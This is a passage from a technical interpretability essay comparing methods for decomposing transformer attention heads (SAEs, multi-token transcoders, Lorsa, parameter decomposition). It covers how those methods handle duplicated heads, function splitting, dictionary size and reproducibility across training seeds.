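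Some of the pieces are also near-duplicates. A query piece that responds to verbs like "is" and "seems" pairs with two key pieces. One responds to "it", and the other mostly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Both pairs detect phrases like "it is", mostly in the same head, and they tend to occur with the same value pieces. The decomposition therefore shows overlapping functions inside one head, which would not be visible in a list of heads.

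A simpler experiment shows the same contrast between attending and writing. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) used an earlier version of the method to decompose a toy model of induction. It found one query piece and one key piece in each layer. It found only one value piece in the first layer, but 11 in the second layer, where the copying happens.

Other decompositions don't test whether heads merge. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) decomposes heads from the Mary-and-John circuit, but it labels each component by its head and examines only one Name Mover, head 9.6, as representative of the others. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts. Comparing these parts across heads could show whether two heads match the same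 features.

### One function, many features

SAEs on attention outputs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa all give each unit one output direction. As Luger and colleagues point out, functions such as copying and succession need many directions, so these methods split each function into many units even where a single unit would describe the function better. Jermyn and colleagues saw similar splitting when they trained features to reproduce attention patterns. Around a thousand induction features, including ones for surnames and for syllables that start with C or K, accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction.

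It is fair to argue that these units aren't redundant, because a unit that copies "you" can't replace one that copies surnames, whereas two similar heads sometimes can replace each other. But a list of units for particular words is a longer explanation than the rule "copy what followed this token last time", which covers every token, including rare ones. If the list were complete, copying should fail for a word that has no unit. If the original heads copy such words just as well, the list leaves out the general rule.

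Researchers could instead regroup the pieces after learning them. Multi-token transcoder features with similar head loadings form sensible clusters, such as ones for induction or punctuation. But Jermyn and colleagues found clusters of every size, with no gap between small and large ones, so the number of functions depends on the cutoff one chooses. Bushnaq and colleagues also have a method for grouping pieces, but rarely needed it to interpret them. Luger and colleagues would prefer units that can write several directions from the start, but don't know how many directions most functions need.

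Dictionary size raises a similar problem, because a larger dictionary may just divide the same functions more finely. Bushnaq and colleagues compared their method with transcoders, which learn features for MLPs. As the transcoder dictionary grew from 4,000 to 32,000 features, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion. Their own method used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces at all four sizes they tried, the largest eight times the smallest. They attribute this stable count to the random and worst-case tests. If the method split one mechanism into many near-copies and marked only one as needed, the tests would switch on the others too, and the output would be too large. This is a good answer to the problem of size, at least for a small model.

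A steady count of units doesn't show that repeated runs find the same ones. Lindsey and colleagues mention randomness in SAE training as one reason it is difficult to match features after the fact. A first check would be to repeat the decomposition on the same model, which tests the method. Applying it to models retrained from new seeds would then test whether the units come from the architecture and data. Heads vary considerably between training runs, especially in the middle layers. Learned units would have an advantage if they recurred more reliably than heads by the same measure.

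All of these methods leave something out. In one of Kamath and colleagues' examples, the model answers a multiple-choice question by attending to a "correct answer" feature, but error terms obscure how that feature arose. Replacing one layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features gave a model no better than GPT-4 after 10% of its training, according to figures that Bushnaq and colleagues cite. Their own pieces, together with a remainder, add up exactly to the original weights, but errors appear when they remove the pieces the model supposedly doesn't need. A 20-step search for the most damaging combination of removals changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83 (identical predictions would give zero). A 160-step search changed them by 25.3, so some supposedly unneeded pieces can matter. They argue that complete resistance to such attacks isn't necessarily desirable, but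 it is unclear how much is enough.

Researchers could test merging more directly by planting a known duplicate. They could halve one head's output and add an identical copy of the halved head, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged. SAEs on attention outputs and Lorsa would pass automatically, because they are trained only on the whole layer's inputs or outputs. Multi-token transcoders and parameter decomposition work with the heads' own patterns or weights, so they could fail by learning extra units for the copy. Making the copy gradually less exact would show how different two heads must be before each method represents them as two functions.
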